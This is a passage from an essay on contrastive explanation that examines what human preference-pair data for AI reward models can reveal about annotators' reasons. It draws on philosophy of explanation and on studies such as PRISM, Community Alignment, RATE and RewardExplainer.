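The "or" is exclusive, so exactly one of the two occurs. Both sides are conditional on the outcome being either the fact or the foil, and X meets the condition if learning it changes the probability that the outcome was the fact.

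Sober doubts that we can usually assume the fact and foil are the only possible outcomes. People can ask why Sutton robbed banks rather than sweet shops without assuming that he had no other options. But Sober allows that the condition might be right if the explanation itself includes the information that no other outcome is possible. A forced choice between two responses meets that requirement, because the background already includes the fact that the annotator must pick A or B. The condition then reduces to whether X changes the probability of picking A. It applies less well when annotators can also reject both responses, as they could in the NVIDIA dataset.

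The regression that Movva and colleagues use comes close to testing this condition, with the feature as X and length as the only thing in K. On Hitchcock's account, their features may therefore look like more than predictors, but whether they are depends heavily on what else belongs in K.

Suppose each pair has one accurate response and one direct response, and these are the same response in 80% of pairs. The annotators care only about accuracy, and pick the accurate response 90% of the time. They will then pick the direct response in 74% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so directness changes the probability that a response is picked. But once we condition on accuracy, directness makes no difference, because annotators pick accurate responses 90% of the time whether or not they are direct. Philosophers say that accuracy screens off directness, and Hitchcock's earlier paper gives this relation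 a central role. A method can screen off directness in this way only if it measures accuracy, which text embeddings do badly.

Sober also objects that when only two outcomes are possible, anything that changes the probability of one changes the probability of the other, so the condition doesn't identify a respect in which they differ. The condition also counts factors that made the actual outcome less likely. B's advice on altitude made the annotator less likely to choose A, but it would still count as relevant to why the annotator chose A.

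For X to explain why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), Sober requires that X describe what caused the fact and caused the foil not to occur, and that X make the fact more probable than the foil. A coin's fairness therefore doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails, and neither does a bias towards tails. Raising the fact's probability is not enough, because the foil may still be more probable. If brevity raised the chance that an annotator would choose response A over response B from 20% to 40%, B was still the more likely choice, so on Sober's account brevity doesn't explain why the annotator chose A.

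This demanding standard limits what a general rule can explain. Sober imagines 1,000 draws from an urn with 20% green balls and 80% red, giving 205 green and 795 red. The mixture explains why each red ball was red rather than green, but not why any green ball was green rather than red. Similarly, even if the rule favouring numbered lists correctly described a cause, it couldn't explain why annotators chose the other response in 28.4% of the PRISM pairs it applied to. When an annotator picks at random between two near-identical greetings, as with the fair coin, there may be nothing that explains why they chose one over the other.

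### Changing the factor

None of these probabilities shows what would happen if someone changed the response. The interventionist account of causation, which Sober adopts in outline and credits to the philosopher James Woodward, is based on the effects of such changes. On this account, one event causes another if changing the system so that the first occurs, instead of some alternative, would make the second more probable. McHugh (2024), in *An Analysis of Difference Making*, describes the underlying idea as a comparison between the presence and absence of a factor, in which something is true in one case but not the other.

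For preference pairs, the test is to change one feature of a response, leave the rest alone and see whether the choice changes. Unlike Lipton's account, this test gives some guidance when the responses differ in several ways. Suppose each feature changes A's lead over B in the Bradley-Terry formula by a fixed amount. Accuracy adds 1.2, brevity adds 0.5, and B's altitude advice subtracts 0.7. A's lead is then 1, so the annotator picks A with probability 0.73. The table shows what each change would do.

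| Change to the pair | A's lead | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Make A as long as B | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Give A the wrong time too | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Remove B's altitude advice | 1.7 | 0.85 |

Brevity and accuracy are both difference-makers here, because removing either would make the annotator less likely to choose A. But only the loss of accuracy would make B the more likely choice. Explaining the choice by saying that A was shorter would therefore be misleading, even though brevity was part of the reason. The effects of real features may not simply add up, and real edits seldom change only one feature, so experiments are needed to determine which feature's removal would reverse the preference.

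The interventionist test also does not distinguish reasons from other causes, so A's position on the screen could pass it as easily as A's brevity. Passing the test supports the causal reading of "because it was more concise" but does not establish the motivational reading.

### Two texts, but one choice

Extraction methods treat a preference pair much as Mill's method treats two cases, by looking for what the chosen text has and the rejected one lacks. Mill's method requires the two cases to share every other possible cause, but two responses to the same prompt always differ in many other ways. Using thousands of pairs helps because incidental differences tend to cancel out, but differences that usually occur together remain hard to separate.

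Another problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the two texts are not two cases of choosing. Gijsbers distinguishes two kinds of contrast that "rather than" can express. A contrast class is a set of alternatives in a single case, only one of which happened, as when Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away. A contrast of parallels compares two actual cases that turned out differently, as with Smith and Jones. To explain the parallels, one applies the same generalisation twice, to show why Smith got paresis and why Jones didn't. Computer scientists who work on explanation similarly distinguish counterfactual questions, about an outcome that didn't happen, from bi-factual questions, about two that did.

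The annotator's choice belongs to the first kind. The annotator made one decision that could have gone either way, and a single generalisation, such as "this annotator picks the quicker answer", would explain it. Gijsbers says the same of two people competing for one prize. Comparing the two texts produces a list of their differences, but it doesn't show what decided the annotator's choice.

These can differ because the annotator has both texts whichever one they choose. If the annotator had chosen B, A might still have been just as short and B just as long, and the difference might have been that the annotator missed the nine minutes or was curious about altitude. Lipton calls such questions backward counterfactuals, since they ask how things would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different, and says they are often too vague to answer. A specific foil helps by holding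 fixed whatever the two cases share. But a comparison of texts covers only changes to the texts, not changes in what the annotator noticed, knew or wanted.

Lipton's work also supplies the best defence of comparing texts. Lipton writes that we would like to compare Smith with the same Smith without paresis, but since we can't observe that, we use Jones as a surrogate. Perhaps the rejected response can likewise stand in for a version of the chosen one that lost. This is reasonable if the texts are very similar. If B were the same six-minute answer with three extra paragraphs, it would be a good surrogate for a longer A. The actual B also gives a different cooking time, so it's a poor one.

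*Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"*, a post on a University of Turku blog, shows how a surrogate can mislead. In its example, the writer's friend bought a house and the writer didn't. The friend has black shoes and the writer has red ones, but this difference explains nothing, because the friend would have bought the house even in red shoes. The difference in their incomes does explain it, because the friend would not have bought the house with less money. The post concludes that comparing actual cases is useful for forming hypotheses, but whether a difference explains anything depends on what would have happened without it. An extracted factor that nobody has tested further therefore seems best treated as a hypothesis.

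Preference data do contain real contrasts of parallels, in which the cases compared are decisions rather than texts. When two annotators disagree about the same pair, a difference between the texts cannot by itself explain why one chose A and the other chose B, because both read the same texts. The explanation has to cite a difference between the annotators or between the circumstances in which they read.

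The Mistral-7b example involves this sort of contrast, since the difference to be explained was why participants born in one region liked the model more than everyone else did. If Mistral-7b was concise for everyone, its conciseness can't explain that difference, just as a drought that also hit neighbouring countries can't explain why only India had a famine. One would have to show that other participants cared less about conciseness, or that they saw longer answers from the same model. The 30 pairs in which the first group chose Mistral-7b contain no information about either.

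### Are contrastive questions really different?

Some philosophers think this apparatus is unnecessary because contrastive questions reduce to ordinary ones. Dennis Temple and John Carroll hold that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P and explaining why Q didn't happen. David-Hillel Ruben holds that it means explaining P and why P "eclipsed" Q, roughly by preventing it. *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, by Shan, reviews these proposals and Michael Strevens's argument against the opposite view, that every explanation is contrastive. Strevens argues that if this view were true, "why P?" would have to mean "why P rather than not-P?". But answering the second question requires explaining why not-P failed to occur, which answering the first does not. He concludes that at least some explanations are not contrastive.

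Shan notes that a contrastivist could choose a more specific foil than not-P, but finds this only partly convincing. Someone who asks why a copper sample burned green may want to know only what produced the green flame, not why it wasn't yellow.

The reductions have trouble too. Ruben's doesn't work for Smith and Jones, since Smith's disease did nothing to protect Jones. Sober points out that Sutton may have robbed the bank rather than the sweet shop because the bank had more money, and rather than the bar because bar owners keep weapons. If Sutton could rob only one of the three, "he robbed the bank and not the shop" and "he robbed the bank and not the bar" describe the same outcome, so the conjunctive theory can't explain why the two "why" questions need different answers.

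These objections are much weaker in a strict two-way choice, because choosing A prevents choosing B, and "chose A and not B" is true exactly when "chose A" is. The dissenters could therefore be right about preference pairs even if they are wrong about Sutton. If they are right, an extracted factor is only part of the explanation. For example, both egg answers are polite, and the annotator might have refused to pick a rude one. Politeness would then help explain the choice of A in the ordinary sense, but comparing A with B would not reveal it.

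If the contrastivists are right, a factor such as brevity could fully answer the question of why the annotator chose A over this particular B, but only that question. The statement "annotators value brevity" leaves out B. Shan describes a compromise, due to Gijsbers, on which contrastive explanations are fragments of a complete explanation that nobody ever gives. Shan doubts that the distinction is still useful once people accept this. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) goes further in the same direction and derives several typical features of explanation from the dynamics of conversation and the assumption that "because" conveys dependence. On any of these views, someone who reports a factor without its foil leaves out information the listener needs.

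In an example of Lipton's, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but perhaps not why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Carroll replies that it explains both. Gijsbers sides with Lipton, because a preference only ranks alternatives. Someone who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more also prefers contemporary plays, and it would be bizarre to give that preference as their reason for seeing *Jumpers*. Similarly, an annotator who thinks both egg answers are useless can prefer A because it wastes less time, and will leave the same label as someone who was delighted with A.

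## How the rejected response limits which reasons can appear

Both egg answers are polite, so the label doesn't show how much the annotator cares about politeness. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so if politeness adds the same amount to each, that amount cancels, whether it is 5 points or 500. Comparing a chosen response with a rejected one can reveal only considerations that they satisfy to different degrees.

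Contrastive explanations may be especially likely to omit the qualities people care about most. Developers train models to be polite, safe and accurate because people want these qualities, so two responses from good models will often share them and differ mainly in length and layout.

Some figures from PRISM fit this account, though they don't establish it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what PRISM participants said they wanted with how they scored responses. Before talking to any model, participants rated how much various qualities mattered to them. Helpfulness and factuality scored highest, at 89.6 and 88.7 out of 100. Participants then scored up to four responses to the same prompt. Of the text features the study measured, length had the strongest association with these scores, though the survey hadn't asked about it. One explanation is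 that the responses differed little in factuality but greatly in length. Another is that the study measured factuality poorly. Its text measure counted numbers and capitalised words, and had almost no relation to how factual participants found the response they chose.

Participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 on average, and rated their chosen responses 85.1 for safety, higher than for any other quality. If the rejected responses were about as safe, safety can't have decided many choices. But participants rated only their chosen responses on these qualities, so the safety of the rejected ones is unknown.

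### How often the responses differ

A dataset may also contain a few pairs that differ in an important respect and many that differ in a minor one. Suppose an annotator gives accuracy a weight of 3 and formatting a weight of 1. The annotator picks the accurate response with probability σ(3) = 0.953 when two responses differ only in accuracy, and the better formatted one with probability σ(1) = 0.731 when they differ only in formatting.

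This annotator now judges 100 pairs, of which 92 differ only in formatting and 8 only in accuracy. Inverse Constitutional AI ranks rules by correct votes minus incorrect votes. If n pairs differ in some feature and the annotator picks the response that has it with probability p, a rule favouring that feature has an expected score of n(2p − 1). The table gives the expected scores for this mix of pairs and for an even mix.

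| Pairs differing in formatting | Pairs differing in accuracy | Score for formatting | Score for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 8 | 42.5 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 23.1 | 45.3 |

With the first mix, formatting scores about six times as high as accuracy, although the annotator cares three times as much about accuracy. The default cut-off of 10% would exclude the accuracy rule from the ranking, because the rule applies to only 8% of pairs. The order reverses with the second mix, which changes the responses but not the annotator's weights. Accuracy would outrank formatting only if at least 34 of the 100 pairs differed in accuracy.

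A regression that estimates a weight per pair avoids this error. It depends on how often the annotator picks the accurate response when the two differ in accuracy, so with enough data it would give weights of about 3 and 1 for either mix. Eight pairs are too few, because there is a 68% chance that the annotator picks the accurate response all eight times. In that case there is no finite best estimate, since a larger weight always fits the labels slightly better. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, 800 would differ in accuracy and this problem would disappear.

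Measuring features in standard deviations, as Movva and colleagues do, can reintroduce the error. If accuracy is +1 or −1 in 8% of pairs and 0 in the others, its standard deviation is √0.08, or about 0.28, and its weight becomes 3 × 0.28 ≈ 0.85. The weight for formatting becomes 1 × √0.92 ≈ 0.96, slightly more than the weight for accuracy. Movva and colleagues also report how much a feature changes a response's chance of winning, which is a better guide here. That change would be about 90 percentage points for accuracy and 46 for formatting, whatever the mix of pairs.

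A feature can have a large effect on win rate even if it is rare. In PRISM, addressing a prompt about abortion directly and substantively raised a response's win rate by 11 points, but this feature occurred in only 4% of the data, which is below Inverse Constitutional AI's cut-off.

Changing the units doesn't help if the two responses in each pair never differ in accuracy. The accuracy column of the regression would then contain only zeros, and a weight of 0 would fit the labels exactly as well as a weight of 3 or 3,000. An analyst couldn't conclude from these labels that annotators don't care about accuracy, because the responses were generated without any differences in accuracy for annotators to judge.

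### Same instruction, different responses

Movva and colleagues found something similar when they compared PRISM with Community Alignment, a dataset collected from 3,603 annotators in five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe that dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Both projects gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. The PRISM team drew responses independently from 21 models, while Zhang and colleagues told a single model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values.

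The measurable preferences therefore differ between the two datasets. In PRISM they concern whether the model engages at all: on abortion or religion, it gives concrete information in one response and declines to answer in the other. In Community Alignment they concern what the responses recommend, such as practical steps or advice about mindset, and luxury or budget options. PRISM annotators marked down responses in which the model wouldn't express a personal opinion on controversial topics (by 14 points), and Community Alignment annotators favoured practical steps (by 17 points). But a PRISM annotator who wanted practical steps may seldom have seen two responses that differed in that way, so these results don't establish that one group values candour and the other practicality.

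Movva and colleagues say the difference "likely" comes from how each team generated responses. They are right to hedge, because the annotators also came from different populations, wrote many of their own prompts, and in Community Alignment mostly worked in languages other than English.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better controlled test. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among responses selected to express different values. The responses differed along two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. People within each country varied widely on both dimensions, but the models varied much less. The researchers sampled four responses to each everyday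 prompt from each of 21 models. On average, at least one of the four expressed traditional values for only 15% of prompts, and at least one expressed survival values for 30%.

The researchers then took the PRISM prompts and had GPT-4o label responses by one value at a time, such as by always picking the more traditional response. The intended reason behind every label was therefore known, although GPT-4o applied it imperfectly (it matched hand-made labels 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other). They trained Llama models on the labels, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained models expressed the value more than the originals did. It chose the models trained on PRISM's own responses about half the time, no better than chance. When the training responses were ones that a single model had deliberately varied, it chose the trained models about 70–90% of the time.

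The improvement also covered secular-rational and self-expression values, which ordinary responses already express. GPT-4o was supposed to favour secular responses every time, and the data were full of them, yet the trained models hardly became more secular. When both responses in a pair are secular, picking one can't reward secularism. Zhang and colleagues tested what models learn from the labels and did not run an extraction method on them, but such a method would have only the same texts and labels to work with.

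Varying the responses in one respect can make them more alike in another. Movva and colleagues describe Community Alignment's responses as relatively consistent in style, presumably because one model wrote them, whereas PRISM's vary more in style and tone. Community Alignment's responses still varied somewhat in style, since its annotators strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs.

### Reasons that depend on the alternative

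Some philosophers would say that when both responses satisfy a consideration, no reason is missing from the data, because that consideration was not a reason for this particular choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* gives the example of a cook whose guests are vegetarian. That is a reason to make vegetable lasagna rather than roast duck, but not rather than mushroom risotto. Contrastivism about reasons generalises from such cases, holding that a fact is a reason for an action only relative to a set of alternatives. On this view, whether the guests' diet is a reason to make lasagna has no answer until the alternatives are specified.

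If this is right, an extracted factor can be a complete reason even though it depends on the foil. When two responses differ only in formatting, better formatting may be the only reason to choose one over the other. The annotator also cares about accuracy, but that gives them no reason to prefer either response. The formatting score of 42.5 is then a fair summary of 92 choices, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of how much the annotator cares about formatting in general.

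Contrastivism is a view about normative reasons, the facts that really favour an action, which are distinct from the annotator's motivating reason. *Deliberation, reasons, and alternatives* (2019) connects the two more closely by arguing that whether it makes sense to use a consideration as a premise in deliberation can depend on the question the person is trying to settle. An annotator can't decide which of two responses is better from the premise that both are accurate. But this doesn't show that they chose based on formatting, since they may have picked at random.

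Critics of contrastivism think ordinary reasons of varying strength can explain the dinner example. On their view, the guests' vegetarianism is a stronger reason to make lasagna than to make duck, but an equally strong reason to make risotto as to make lasagna. Snedegar replies in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons* that this gives "rather than" a meaning it doesn't have elsewhere. "Bob went to the store rather than to the gym" means roughly that he went to the store and not to the gym, and has nothing to do with the strength of reasons.

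Snedegar argues that the critics would run into problems if they adopted the "and not" reading. Suppose someone is out of shape, lives twenty miles from campus and doesn't want to arrive exhausted. The distance is a reason to drive rather than cycle, and also a reason to cycle rather than run. If "rather than" means that the distance is a reason for one option and no reason for the other, then it both is and isn't a reason to cycle. If it means a reason for one and a reason against the other, there is no contradiction, but the wish to avoid exhaustion makes the distance both a reason to cycle and a reason not to. Snedegar finds this implausible. A contrastivist can avoid it by saying that the distance favours cycling over running and driving over cycling.

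Fogal and Sylvan's *Contextualism about Epistemic Reasons* describes another reply, which concerns reasons for belief. An animal's stripes seem to be a reason to believe it is a zebra, until someone raises the possibility that it is a mule with painted stripes. A critic can say that the stripes are a reason all along, and that calling them one merely suggests a comparison, which the speaker can withdraw. For example, a speaker could say that the stripes are a reason to believe the animal is a zebra, then add that they are just as much a reason to believe it is a painted mule.

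The argument from the meaning of "rather than" seems a weak basis for conclusions about annotators. The critics' first reply also matches the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response its own score and then subtracts. Snedegar allows for a similar "shallow" contrastivism, on which talk about reasons is comparative but rests on how strongly a fact favours each option separately, though Snedegar prefers a deeper version. When an annotator sees two accurate responses, the critics would say that accuracy was a reason to choose either one, even though the label doesn't show it, while Snedegar would say that accuracy was no reason to choose one over the other. Neither side would accept that because formatting favoured A over B, it would also favour A over some third response.

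### What carries over to a new foil

If reasons could change in any way when the alternatives changed, a factor extracted from one set of pairs would be useless for predicting choices in another. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, treats such unrestricted variation as a serious problem for contrastivism and proposes limits on it. If the benefits of exertion are a reason to jog to a café rather than walk, and to walk rather than drive, they must also be a reason to jog rather than drive. If high blood pressure is a reason to order fish when the menu has fish, pork and beef, it remains one when the kitchen runs out of pork. If it is a reason against ordering beef, it remains one when a salad is added to the menu.

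Snedegar derives these limits from objectives, such as getting fit. Each objective ranks the options by how well they promote it, and the ranking stays the same whichever options are compared. A fact is a reason for an option, out of a given set, if it explains why that option promotes some objective better than every other option in the set. In the dinner example, the objective might be that the guests can eat the meal. Lasagna and risotto tie for first place and duck comes last, and this ranking determines what the guests' vegetarianism favours in all three comparisons.

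An extracted factor usually leaves out the annotator's objective. "More concise" only describes the response. The annotator may have liked the one-line egg answer because they were in a hurry, or because long answers strike them as evasive. Suppose a new response just says "It depends on the egg." It is quick to read but evasive, so an annotator in a hurry would rank it above B's four paragraphs, while one who dislikes evasion would rank it below them. Anyone who applies "more concise" to the new response has to guess which objective the annotator had.

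Lillehammer (2017), reviewing Snedegar's book *Contrastive Reasons*, doubts that anyone can identify the objectives independently of the alternatives and the reasons. This is a practical problem for preference data, because an analyst has to infer annotators' objectives from their choices among responses that someone else supplied, and might infer different objectives if those responses were different.

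### Who should choose the foil

In conversation, people usually know which alternatives they are discussing. With preference data, the people involved may have different alternatives in mind. The annotator judges which of two responses is better. The developer chose those two, often just by picking the models that wrote them. A reader of the results may want to know what annotators want from AI, which is a question about many responses that no annotator saw.

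Critics of contrastivism about obligation object that it goes wrong when every alternative is bad. If the only options are to burn down a neighbour's house while she is at work and to burn it down with her inside, the theory implies that you are obligated to burn it down while she is at work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that in any ordinary context other options are relevant, such as taking her some cookies. That seems a fair defence of the theory, but a preference pair contains no other options, so when both responses are bad, an extraction method will report the features of the less bad one as preferred.

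The right foils depend on the claim someone wants to make. Predicting what a reward model will learn from a dataset requires the actual rejected responses. A developer deciding whether to replace a model needs to compare the new model's responses with those that users get now. Zhang and colleagues included a similar comparison in the first turn of each conversation, where one of the four responses was an ordinary one from Llama.

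Claims about what a community wants are much harder to support, because the responses have to include what its members would ask for. In Zhang and colleagues' method of varying the responses, a language model determines what "diverse values" covers. In their tests, the method raised the share of prompts with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%. Despite these large gains, 40% of prompts still had no traditional response and 47% had no survival response. Annotators could also write the answer they would have liked to see, which would give them some say in the alternatives.

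Some annotators may not have a foil in mind. The philosopher Andrew Jordan objects to contrastivism on the grounds that a good person takes a sick pet to the vet without considering any alternative. According to the encyclopedia, this is a problem only if the agent's own thoughts determine the set of alternatives. But motivating reasons do depend on the agent's thoughts. If an annotator reads response A, is satisfied and barely glances at B, then B's faults were probably not the annotator's reason for choosing A, even though B is the foil in the dataset.

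### Comparing one response with several others

In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators see up to four responses at a time, which can separate factors that vary together in a single pair. The egg example could include two more answers: C, which gives the right time in four paragraphs, and D, which gives the wrong time in one line.

| | Right time | Wrong time |
|---|---|---|
| One line | A | D |
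| Four paragraphs | C | B |

Response A is both more accurate and shorter than B, so choosing A over B doesn't show which quality mattered. If annotators regularly choose A over C, which is as accurate but longer, brevity probably matters to them, and if they choose A over D, which is as short but less accurate, accuracy probably does. But an annotator who marks only the best of the four responses settles just three of the six possible pairs. That leaves out the comparison between C and D, which would show whether accuracy or brevity matters more. PRISM participants scored every response, so their data include such comparisons.

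Under Snedegar's definition, neither accuracy nor brevity is a reason to choose A out of the four, because C is equally accurate and D is equally short. Snedegar admits that such ties produce counterintuitive results, but points out that an objective on which options tie still gives reasons against the worse options. It can also favour the tied options when someone groups them as one, so wanting the right time is a reason to choose "A or C" over B and D. Wanting an answer that is both right and quick favours A over the other three, but a method that tests factors one at a time could easily miss that combination.

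Splitting a choice among four responses into pairs also doesn't remove any influence the other two responses had on how the annotator compared each pair. Snedegar imagines someone picking the brightest of three colours, where A looks brighter than B only when C is present. If they compare only A and B while C is still in view, A still looks brighter. Likewise, an analyst can extract the pair A and B from a set of four responses, but the annotator judged them with C and D on the screen and might have judged them differently if C and D had been absent.

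When annotators choose from the same responses, their disagreements can't be explained by some having had better options than others. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts for which at least ten annotators saw the same responses.

Adding more responses of the same kind helps little, as PRISM's 21 models show. The egg table is informative because C and D each differ from A in exactly one respect. Separate models almost never produce responses that differ in only one respect, so someone would have to write them deliberately.

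## Testing which difference produced the choice

Without response pairs written to differ in only one respect, an analyst has to separate the differences statistically. Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs and always choose the more complete answer. More complete answers are usually longer, so the chosen answer is also the longer one in 80 of the pairs.

| | More complete answer is longer | More complete answer is shorter |
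|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 80 | 20 |
| Annotators choose the longer answer | 80 | 0 |
| Annotators choose the more complete answer | 80 | 20 |

Length did not influence any of these choices, but "longer" still predicts 80% of them, far better than most of the rules that Inverse Constitutional AI found in real data.

### What a regression can separate

A regression that includes both features correctly attributes the choices to completeness. In the 20 pairs where the more complete answer is shorter, annotators still choose it every time, so length doesn't help predict the choice once completeness is known. Movva and colleagues ran a similar check on Chatbot Arena, where responses that avoided sexual content won less often. Many of these responses might be refusals, and annotators might have been rejecting only the refusal. But the effect persisted when the researchers controlled for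 refusals and when they dropped every pair that contained an explicit one.

This works only if someone has measured completeness. A regression on length alone estimates odds of four to one in favour of the longer answer, and a million more pairs would make that estimate more precise without removing its omitted-variable bias. The same kind of bias may explain an odd result in Community Alignment, where mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability had little to do with what these prompts asked. Annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant material, but the regression had no term for relevance.

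Measuring both features doesn't help if they always coincide. Suppose the more complete answer is also the longer one in all 100 pairs, and annotators choose it 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two features together must then raise its score about 2.2 above the other answer's. Completeness could contribute all of that, or length could, or each could contribute 1.1. All of these splits fit the labels equally well, and collecting more labels on pairs like these wouldn't distinguish them.

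Real features usually fall somewhere in between. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference learning as a causal inference problem. They give completeness and conciseness as an example of features that are hard to separate, because few answers are both complete and concise. The missing condition, which they call latent positivity, is that every combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data. If length and completeness coincided in 98 of the 100 pairs, only the choices in the other two pairs could provide evidence about which one mattered.

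They also measured how much this matters to a reward model. They took responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preference labels by weighting the scores 25% and 75%. They then trained reward models on the texts and labels but not the scores. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, the model predicted 67.8% of labels on new pairs of the same kind, but only 59.7% on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. At a correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. Some gap remained even with no correlation (69.3% and 64.5%), so correlation isn't the whole cause. But as the correlation rose, the model got worse at telling the two qualities apart, while its accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changed. A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme, since the two qualities have a correlation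 of 0.63 in the full dataset, and length and completeness have a correlation of 0.6 in the 100 pairs above.

Differences between annotators can mislead in a similar way. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. If experts get most of the answers with jargon, an analyst who pools all users could conclude that jargon appeals to people in general. Chatbot Arena and PRISM are both open to this problem, because participants wrote their own prompts and then judged the answers. Assigning pairs to annotators at random would remove it. But random assignment shows only that the text as a whole affected the choice, not whether its length or its completeness did, since the longer text would still usually be the more complete one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend collecting data in which researchers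 control the features.

### Edits that flip a preference

One way to control a feature is to edit it. This edit, called a counterfactual rewrite, applies Woodward's test of causation. Language models can now produce such rewrites with little effort, and most work so far has used them to study reward models.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a pair in which a reward model scores one response higher. They ask GPT-4o to make the winner worse, or the loser better, on each of 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and verbosity. GPT-4o picks out the words relevant to the attribute, then makes edits centred on them. An edit that reverses which response scores higher is a counterfactual, and one that leaves the original winner ahead is a semifactual, an "even if" case.

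These edits can distinguish between models that make the same choice. In one comparison, two reward models both scored a response that withheld private information about a phone number above one that tried to find the number's owner. The first model's preference reversed when an edit made the winner less appropriate in tone, less assertive or less relevant. The second model's preference reversed only when an edit made the winner less sensitive or less informative, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that its choice had the more trustworthy basis. The original pairs and their labels would not have shown this difference, or that the second model, in a pair about betting on dog fights, gave the winner a higher score after an edit made it disrespectful to the user.

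The method often finds no edit that flips the preference. On a dataset of short answers about helpfulness, it found such edits for both responses in 80% of comparisons. On HelpSteer2, where answers run to about 800 words, it did so in 33%. The method can also test only the 15 attributes on its list.

### Rewriting twice

A rewriting model rarely changes only what it is asked to change. For example, GPT-4o may also correct the spelling when asked to make a film review more positive, so a higher score could come from either change.

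Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They first rewrite a response to remove a feature, then rewrite the result to put the feature back, and compare the two rewrites with each other. For a response y that has the feature, with R as the reward model's score,

effect = R(feature removed, then restored) − R(feature removed)

The comparison is then between two rewrites, without the original. If the rewriter always corrects spelling, both texts are spelled correctly, so spelling no longer contributes to the difference in score.

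Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as typos were added.

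The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and that they add to the score independently of the feature. Spelling corrections probably satisfy the first assumption, but length edits may not, since a model can drop facts when it shortens an answer and invent them when it lengthens one.

The instruction to the rewriter also determines which feature is tested. A rewriter can make an answer longer by repeating points or by covering more cases, which are different features. Reber and colleagues accept that judging whether a rewrite is good remains subjective. On real reward models, their estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from simply comparing long answers with short ones, a method that has the same problem as the 80 pairs. They suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards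 length may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons.

### Adding the factor to the loser and removing it from the winner

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed list of features. A language model called the explainer receives a pair and which response the reward model scored higher, then writes possible factors in its own words. A second model adds each factor to the losing response and removes it from the winner. A factor passes both tests if adding it raises the loser's score and removing it lowers the winner's. The researchers trained the explainer to favour factors that pass both.

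The table gives results for one reward model, FsfairX, on 300 new pairs with three factors each. The explainer in the first row, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, did best. For the last row, GPT-4o chose three factors per pair from Jiang and colleagues' list.

| Source of the factors | Predicts the preference | Passes when added to loser | Passes when removed from winner | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
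| RewardExplainer | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Fixed list | 74.5% | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |

The first column measures very little, although its result sounds the most impressive. Another language model receives one factor and the two responses, in random order, and predicts which response would score higher if that factor were the only criterion. The prediction is correct if it picks the winner. It will therefore be correct whenever the factor describes something the winner has more of, and the explainer had already been told which response won. If the winning six-minute egg answer mentions cold water and the other answer doesn't, "mentions cold water" predicts the preference correctly, whether or not cold water affected the score.

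The edit tests are causal, but a factor passes if the edit moves the score in the right direction by any amount, even if the preference doesn't flip. If edits moved scores at random, about half of the factors would pass each test and about a quarter would pass both. The best explainer clearly does better than that, but 51.6% of its factors still failed at least one test.

Some of those factors were presumably wrong, but others may never have been properly tested. An earlier step screens out factors that are not clearly stronger in the winner, and the rewriting model may return nothing when it can't make a small edit. These cases seem to count as failures, because the best explainer's percentages fit a total of 900, the number of factors it wrote. That would also explain why GPT-4o's factors passed each test less than half the time.

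In He and colleagues' own check, two language models rated a sample of edits for a different reward model highly, with average scores between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10. But in two of the published examples, the edit changed more than the intended factor. One factor was that the winner "invites the user to specify the type of wave". To add this to the losing answer, the rewriter replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with a question about which type of wave the user meant, and the score rose by 2.47. Deleting the invitation from the winner lowered the score by only 0.31, so most of the first change may have come from losing the question about the moon. In the other example, the rewriter made an answer about flying cattle more direct by opening it with "No—cattle cannot fly". The original had been muddled about whether cattle have wings, so the edit also made the answer more clearly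 correct.

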